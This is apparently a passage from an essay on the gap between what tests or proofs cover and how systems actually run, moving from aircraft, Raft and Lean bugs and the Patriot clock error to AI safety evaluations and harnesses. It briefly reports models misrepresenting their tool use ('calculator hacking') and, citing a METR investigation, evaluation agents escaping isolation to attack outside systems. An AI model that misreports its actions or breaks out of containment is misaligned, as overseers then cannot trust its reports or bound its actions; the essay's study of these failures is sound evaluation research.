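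The FAA required changes to each part of this before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates once per high-angle event and stops at a point where the pilot can still control the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This removes the assumption about reaction times, so nobody has to prove it. A wider review found an extremely remote computer fault that violated this requirement because it also needed a timely response from the pilots, so Boeing added a monitor that automatically shuts down the erroneous commands.

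### What 3,000 clean tests show

For an AI system, a short calculation shows how much a small gap between E and U can cost. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

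With n = 3,000 the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This holds only for the population from which the testers drew their prompts. Let q be the share of real use that lies outside that population. The tests say nothing about failures there, so the worst case is that the model fails every time, and the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − q)(3/n) + q

| Clean tests (n) | Use outside the tested population (q) | Bound on the failure rate |
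|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 2.1% |
| 300,000 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If the tests miss 2% of actual use, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 21 times as high, and running a hundred times as many of the same tests barely lowers it. A few tests of the missed 2% can lower it much more. If the testers also draw 300 prompts from that 2% and the model passes them all, the bound falls to about 0.15%, even after an adjustment for combining two estimates.

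The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. A model that behaves well on the tested prompts will probably behave well on many others, but that is a judgement about how models generalise, which the 3,000 tests do not support. In practice q is also unknown. Many safety evaluations use prompts that their designers wrote or chose because they were difficult, and such prompts are not a random sample of anything users do.

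### Replaying real conversations

One way to reduce q is to draw the test prompts from real use. OpenAI calls this approach deployment simulation and published a study of it in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers take conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and another model to grade the replies for known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

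The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or the encouragement of delusions, and nine concern the model's honesty and conduct, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, but before they looked at the results, they improved the method and revised the forecasts.

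The main result is that deployment simulation usually predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test for this, a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of its six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change.

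These 13 cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. Without the threshold of 1.5, the gap is smaller, at 20 of 27 right against 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got 7 of 9 right. The advantage is therefore mostly in detecting large changes, which are probably the ones a developer most needs to know about, but it rests on only 13 cases.

The results did not support the main preregistered hypothesis, that deployment simulation would forecast rates for GPT-5.4 more accurately than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues say this is partly because many rates hardly changed, which makes "no change" hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least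 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer in 8. The results did support a second hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

### A 21-fold miss

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of about 3.

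A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / forecast)

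In the first ratio, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference suggests that the environment is the cause. In the second, the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Imitating it perfectly would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. The users' messages caused less error, at least between models released a few months apart. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used in production, which they have since fixed. As with Ariane 5, using a substitute for part of the real system hid a fault.

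Real use is harder to imitate when the model has tools, because an agent that edits files and sends network requests depends on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A model asked to tell a real session from a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

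An assurance argument can also wrongly assume that a test environment is contained. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached and attacked outside systems, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

### What the simulation leaves out

The main study covers only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improvement. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. For a claim about everything OpenAI's models do, all the excluded traffic counts towards q. The API may matter most, because each company that uses it can supply its own instructions and tools.

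The method also tests only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns. However, preliminary experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much. Rare failures are a more serious limit. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Old conversations also cannot show what users will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

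Researchers outside OpenAI have no access to its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public conversations are therefore a usable substitute for private data when forecasting average rates, though the forecasts could be much worse for uses that hardly existed in 2024, such as long sessions with coding agents.

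### How much carries over to AI

The answer to the first two of the three questions is again yes, because developers test a model in one set of conditions and make claims about another. They usually assume, without checking, that the tests represent real use. Deployment simulation is an exception, since it compares its forecasts with real traffic, but only after release and for only part of the traffic.

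Some of the engineering remedies work well for the third question. Running evaluations on the same software that serves users is a close counterpart to testing with the real equipment, and the error decomposition suggests that this would remove the largest errors. The FAA's solution also applies. A developer who doubts that users will notice a harmful action in time can design the service so that safety doesn't depend on it, for instance by blocking the action until someone approves it.

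The analogy with Ariane 5 is only partial, because the operating range of a public language model is much harder to state. Ariane 5's engineers could have written down the planned trajectory and calculated the largest horizontal bias it would produce. Nobody can list what a public model's users will type or calculate the worst input, and there is no reliable way to make the model refuse everything unlike its tests. Sampling real conversations gives good estimates of common failures but does not cover rare or new ones.

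## From the checked design to the running program

A program that has the right specification and runs only in the conditions its engineers planned for can still fail because the proof covers just part of it. Proofs about programs usually concern a core that does pure computation. The core relies on connecting code, which researchers call the shim layer, to read files, send messages and take requests from users. This code often has no proof, and the proof of the core assumes that the shim behaves in a certain way, for example that it passes on each request whole.

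Sometimes even the core has no proof, because programmers wrote it by hand from a proved design. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same data in sync across several servers, has a machine-checked proof, but hundreds of groups have written their own versions from the published description. In 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells a testing tool, reported bugs in every version they had tested.

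The worst bug they describe is in HashiCorp's version and comes from an optimisation. Raft's design assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. HashiCorp's code handles heartbeats, the short messages that show a leader is still active, on a separate thread. But a heartbeat from a newer leader also raises the server's term number, which identifies the current leader's period as leader. If an outdated leader receives such a heartbeat while preparing a new entry, the entry gets the new leader's term number. Other servers can't distinguish it from a genuine entry, and the copies of the data diverge.

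### Sixteen bugs around three proved cores

Developers can avoid hand translation by proving the implementation itself correct, or by generating it from the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which the MIT lecture notes summarise, examined three systems built in these ways: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and ran it while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and causing system errors. They searched the proved protocols for more than eight months and found no mistakes, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the shim layer, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

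One of the simplest bugs was in Verdi's server, which receives requests over TCP. TCP delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. A program reads the bytes by calling a function named recv, which may return a whole request or only the first part of it. Verdi's shim called recv once and treated the result as complete. If a client sent 1,000 bytes and 600 arrived first, the server would try to decode the 600 as a full request, hit an error that no code handled, and crash. The proof covers what the core does with a request, but this crash happened before the core received one. The fix is to store the incoming bytes until the request is complete.

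Five of the 11 shim bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. Nine made servers crash or hang. In one disk bug, Verdi erased its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

Another bug shows that a server can crash even when there are "no bugs in the proved protocols". When a server falls behind, the leader uses a function generated from verified code to list the entries that server is missing. The function calls itself once per entry, and each call uses stack memory. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The function is correct in the logic, where memory has no limit. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the fault appears only when the code runs on a real machine.

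The tool bugs did no harm to the running servers but made the proofs worthless as evidence. IronFleet's build tool failed to notice that its prover had crashed, so it accepted even a program that asserted "false". The prover had crashed because the package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. Fonseca and colleagues also tested IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the code so that the server no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

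A proved component can misbehave only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the prover contains another that hides it, while a single mistake in the shim can cause misbehavior on its own. This is consistent with IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim bugs.

All three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small number to generalise from. The researchers concentrated on source code and specifications and left out the operating system and hardware, so they may have undercounted faults there. They also found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified systems, which suggests that the proofs help. But they warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report bugs.

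### 106 million runs of lean-zip

A test in April 2026 had a similar result. lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it believed was flawless. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in many variations of sample files, for about 19 hours.

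The agent found no memory fault in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs. This is good evidence about crashes and memory errors, which its tools detect, but the claim that the output is correct still rests mainly on the proof.

The agent did find two faults outside the proofs. One was in the Lean runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to start again from zero. With n at that maximum,

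24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read up to n bytes into that space, which could overwrite adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header was enough to trigger this. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026) records the fix, which makes the same request produce an out-of-memory error.

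The other fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The parser read the size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the actual file size. A tiny archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have prevented the crash and stopped the malicious file from reaching the runtime's faulty addition. But the fault would have remained in the runtime for every other Lean program, and no Lean proof could have revealed it, because every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct.

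### One function with two answers

Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition, or it can compile the expression to machine code and run that, which is much faster. The two results are supposed to agree, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports a case from September 2026 in which they did not.

The function, String.Pos.Raw.extract, cuts a piece out of a text. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the entire original text. An option called native_decide lets a proof use the compiled answer. Trail of Bits, a security company, used the logical definition to prove that the piece was empty and native_decide to prove that it was not. From this contradiction the company derived a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked as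 successful.

The fault was in the compiled version of this one function. The kernel, which checks the proofs, worked as designed. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault, and version 4.34.0 fixed it.

The flaw puts in doubt only those proofs that rely on native evaluation. A reader can identify them because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and native evaluation appears as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that independent checkers can't check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. A compiled program that called the function with a huge position was also at risk, even if its own proof was sound, because the proof described the function's logical definition and the computer ran the compiled implementation.

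Bugs in the kernel are more serious because they can affect proofs that never use compiled code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes one that let a malicious program prove any statement. A false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, revealed the bug. According to the official account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug.

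The kernel is a program that needs the runtime. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists three more ways to prove a false statement, which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. Two used bugs in the kernel. The third made a 32-bit counter in the runtime overflow, which could corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. All three needed specially constructed input, so they matter mostly to people who accept proofs from strangers or AI systems without reviewing them.

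### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In an AI product, the harness around the model does the job of the shim layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes failures in this layer. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the cause was not in the weights or the inference stack. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate changes to the harness.

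The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, so scores measured at high effort no longer described what most users were getting. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

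The second change contained a bug. A harness normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including its earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers cache recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but delete them from the cache after a period without activity. A change to the harness on 26 March was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the harness kept discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message during a task, the harness discarded even the reasoning behind that task. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

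This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Some staff also used an internal version for trying out new features, and an experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. Testing the public version didn't help much either, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

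The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It passed several weeks of tests, and Anthropic released it on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

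A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model's true success rate falls from 70% to 67%, and testers try each version on a separate set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the drop itself. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the testers would need about 3,800 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number, often by a lot, but a small test can easily show "no regression" when there is one.

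### Different scores from the same weights

Evaluations have a harness too, and its settings can matter more than the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the weights fixed and changed one setting at a time, testing on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge).

| What changed | Model and test | Lowest score | Highest score |
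|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Rule for finding the final answer in the text | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Order of five worked examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt template and scoring method | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.1% | 77.2% |

In the second row, even the model's output was identical, and only the program that read it differed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect on one other model, whose GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the rule changed.

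The last row is a mismatch of the same kind as Verdi's recv bug. Evaluators can score a multiple-choice test by letting the model write an answer and looking for the letter, or by reading the probability the model gives each letter at the first position of its reply. The second method works only if the reply would begin with an answer letter, which it did not reliably do with this prompt template. Three other combinations of template and method gave scores within two points of each other. The gap between the two methods also varied by model, and Verma measured it at 56 points on Qwen, 12.6 on Llama and 1.6 on Mistral, so a fixed adjustment cannot correct for it.

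The scoring method can reverse a ranking. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, Gemma-4 beats Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% when scored by probabilities but loses by 45.7% to 85.9% when scored by written answers. Most differences are smaller. When the same study varied the prompt style across ten models, the largest spread was 40 points and the median was 7.

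The evidence on how much an agent's success depends on its harness is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness only 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

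The 0.3% figure is small but not quite negligible. A result that is either success or failure has a variance of at most 0.25, so 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation between harnesses of up to √(0.003 × 0.25), or 2.7 percentage points. Papers often present gains of that size as progress in models. An average over models can also hide effects that cancel out. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses across seven models and finds that none leads consistently, because a harness that helps one model can hurt another. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Competent harnesses therefore probably differ little on average, but connecting one badly can greatly lower its score.

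### Is the harness a shim layer?

The answer to the first of the three questions is yes whenever a developer tests a model in one harness and makes a claim about a product that uses another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several harnesses if the claim is about the model, and treating the harness as part of the system if the claim is about the product. Treating the harness as part of the system closes the gap only until the next release, and popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. The answer to the second question is also yes, because developers seldom check after each release that the old results still hold.

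The answer to the third question depends on what changed. The code that discarded Claude's reasoning was ordinary software with a clear requirement to discard it only once. An automated test could resume an idle session, send two messages and check that the second request still contained the reasoning from the first. For shim layers, Fonseca and colleagues recommend writing down what the core needs from the connecting code and testing for it, and that remedy applies directly to faults of this kind.

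It is only partial for instructions and settings. Nobody can write down what a model needs from the wording of its prompt, so developers have no requirement to test the length instruction against. They can only repeat the evaluations and hope they are broad enough. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, which would expose them to the same faults as customers.

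## From real numbers to computer arithmetic

Arithmetic can break a guarantee even when every line of a program matches the proved design. Designers usually reason with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space and rounds whatever does not fit.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A fixed-point number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits, four of them for the fraction, a computer can represent every multiple of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. A result outside the range overflows, as Ariane 5's horizontal bias value did.

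Floating-point numbers cover a much wider range because they work like scientific notation:

±(1 + k/2^p) × 2^E

Here k and E are whole numbers and p is the number of bits for the fraction, which is 23 in single precision (32 bits in all) and 52 in double precision (64 bits). The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. In single precision the gap just above 1 is about 0.0000001, but just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it is 2. The number 2^24 + 1 therefore falls midway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2^24. This gives

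(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0 in single precision
(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 1 in double precision
(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1 in both

In single precision, the first and last lines give different results, although they add the same three numbers in a different order. This matters for neural networks because each neuron adds hundreds or thousands of products. Parallel hardware splits such a sum into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together.

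Rounding can also stop a function from being monotonic. Some networks use SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which in real arithmetic never decreases as x increases. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in single precision. For x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but for x = 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator rounds up, which makes the fraction too small.

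### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, attributes the failure to an error in how the battery calculated time.

After the radar detected a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that point. The prediction used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, which never ends, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits.

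From GAO's figures, the computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the software had cut 0.1 off after 23 binary digits. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about 0.000000095. The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, and the battery had been running for slightly longer than that:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

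GAO calculated how far this error moves the range gate:

| Hours of continuous operation | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, that shift is five times the shift at 20 hours, when the system starts to lose its target.

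### A correction in only some of the places

Skeel noticed that the cut-off value of 0.1 does not explain the failure by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the battery started. If the program converts both pulse times, t₁ and t₂, in the same way, it gets

t₂(1 − 2^−20) − t₁(1 − 2^−20) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − 2^−20)

This is wrong by only a millionth of a short interval. But programmers had modified the software several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a more accurate routine for converting the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

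t₂ − t₁(1 − 2^−20) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2^−20 × t₁

The extra term grows for as long as the battery runs and reaches 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. Making some of the conversions more accurate had stopped the errors from cancelling. This part of the explanation comes from Skeel's own inquiries, while GAO's account describes only the loss of precision.

The error would still have been harmless if the battery had run for only a few hours at a time. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move often to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place to guard fixed sites. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a target when the shift reaches 50%, and the shift is proportional to running time, so a battery could run for about 20 hours before it lost targets. Army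 officials did not calculate this limit, because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long.

Army officials released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Switching a battery off and on would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

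### Proofs about a network that no computer runs

A tiny change to an image can change how a neural network classifies it. Robustness verification tries to prove that, for a given image x and radius ε, the network assigns every input within distance ε of x to the same class as x.

Most verifiers prove this for a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds at almost every step, so it computes a different function. A verifier can correctly bound the real-valued network's outputs and still fail to bound the deployed network's outputs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because its conclusion would still be about the real-valued network.

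In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that such proofs can fail in practice. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They took 32 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and ran the networks with five implementations of the same mathematical operation, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image that the deployed network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. All five implementations had failures, and a fast method with larger rounding errors had the most, with 32.

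The 26% failure rate far overestimates the rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. CROWN, a more conservative verifier that sometimes fails to prove true statements, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones. Its conservatism left room for rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard could still make it give false guarantees when they were free to choose the network's weights.

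### Bounds that miss the computed answer

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic. They carry a lower and an upper bound through each step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the interval can fail to contain the answer the computer produces.

The earlier sum shows why. In single precision, a verifier that evaluates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right gets the interval [1, 1], because no step needs rounding. A computer that evaluates it as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the computer's order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both the exact and the computed answers.

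In general, the bounds hold if the computer always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order. If the computer may add in any order, the interval a verifier computes for one order can miss a result that another order produces. Sorting the numbers does not solve this, because adding them from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast for every large sum.

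They then tested existing verifiers on digit classifiers that they had altered to behave differently in different numerical environments. One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time. The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images, and counted a verifier as successful only if it certified none of them.

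| What the altered network responds to | Successful configurations (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 |
| Order of addition, easiest case | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 |

No verifier succeeded on all four networks. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the harder case to luck, for example because some verifiers happened to use wider intervals. The hardest case is more debatable, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments they tested. They still count it as a failure because a proof is supposed to cover every order of operations that could occur.

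### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Such a network would have to be trained deliberately, so these results are little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false guarantees from a verifier that computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched the certified test images at the radii researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none.

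The result changed when Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those guarantees were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 guarantees, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is therefore probably a small risk for a developer who trains a network and verifies it in 32-bit arithmetic, but it is a serious risk for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a proof.

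### What a sound guarantee costs

Murray's remedy is a form of the margin rule. Let m be the computed gap between the score of the chosen class and that of a rival, L the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input, and R a bound on the rounding errors. The network is robust at x if, for every rival class,

m − Lε − R > 0

The bound R allows for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof fixes one order. On five of six networks, including R reduced the share of certified test images by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, and extra measurements in double precision raised it to 33.0%.

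The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The worst-case relative error of a sum grows roughly as n × u, where n is the number of terms and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and u is 2^−11 in the 16-bit format, so n × u is 1.5. The bound therefore allows an error larger than the combined size of the terms. In single precision, n × u is about 0.0002.

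Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order, because adding fixed-point numbers is exact unless the result overflows, which engineers have to rule out separately. If the hardware caps results at 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. Converting a trained network to fixed point also changes its weights, so the proof has to be about the converted network. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) found that the errors from using fewer bits in image classifiers are rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occur.

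In theory, verifying the converted network is no harder than verifying the original. Both problems are NP-complete when the requirements are linear constraints. Sälzer and Lange proved this for the original network in 2021, and Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved it for the converted network in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. Verifying a large network of either kind can still take far too long.

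Floating-point hardware can give the same exactness if the numbers stay small enough. Single precision represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that adding numbers in any order causes no rounding if the inputs and weights are multiples of suitable powers of two and the absolute values in each sum add up to at most 2^24 of the resulting units. With this rule and related methods, they proved 12 of 15 small networks exactly correct for every input in a stated range. One of them checks 16-digit card numbers, which have 10^16 possible values. But a language model had written these networks' weights from a specification, mostly as small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Trained weights rarely have this form. Common ways of speeding up a network, such as 16-bit arithmetic, also invalidate the proofs.

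The remaining option is to tie the proof to one deterministic environment, with a known order of operations, precision and rounding rule. Szász and colleagues expect interval methods to be sound there. The developer then can't use any optimisation that changes the order, and needs a new proof for each new chip or library. The proof also has to describe the actual code, and current tools are poor at this. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest of which was a network with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about a fifth of their definite verdicts were wrong.

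### From small classifiers to language models

The proof for a verified classifier is about a network that computes with real numbers, but the claim is about the network a computer runs, so the answer to the first of the three questions is yes. Most verifiers assume real arithmetic without checking how far the deployed network departs from it, so for them the answer to the second is also yes.

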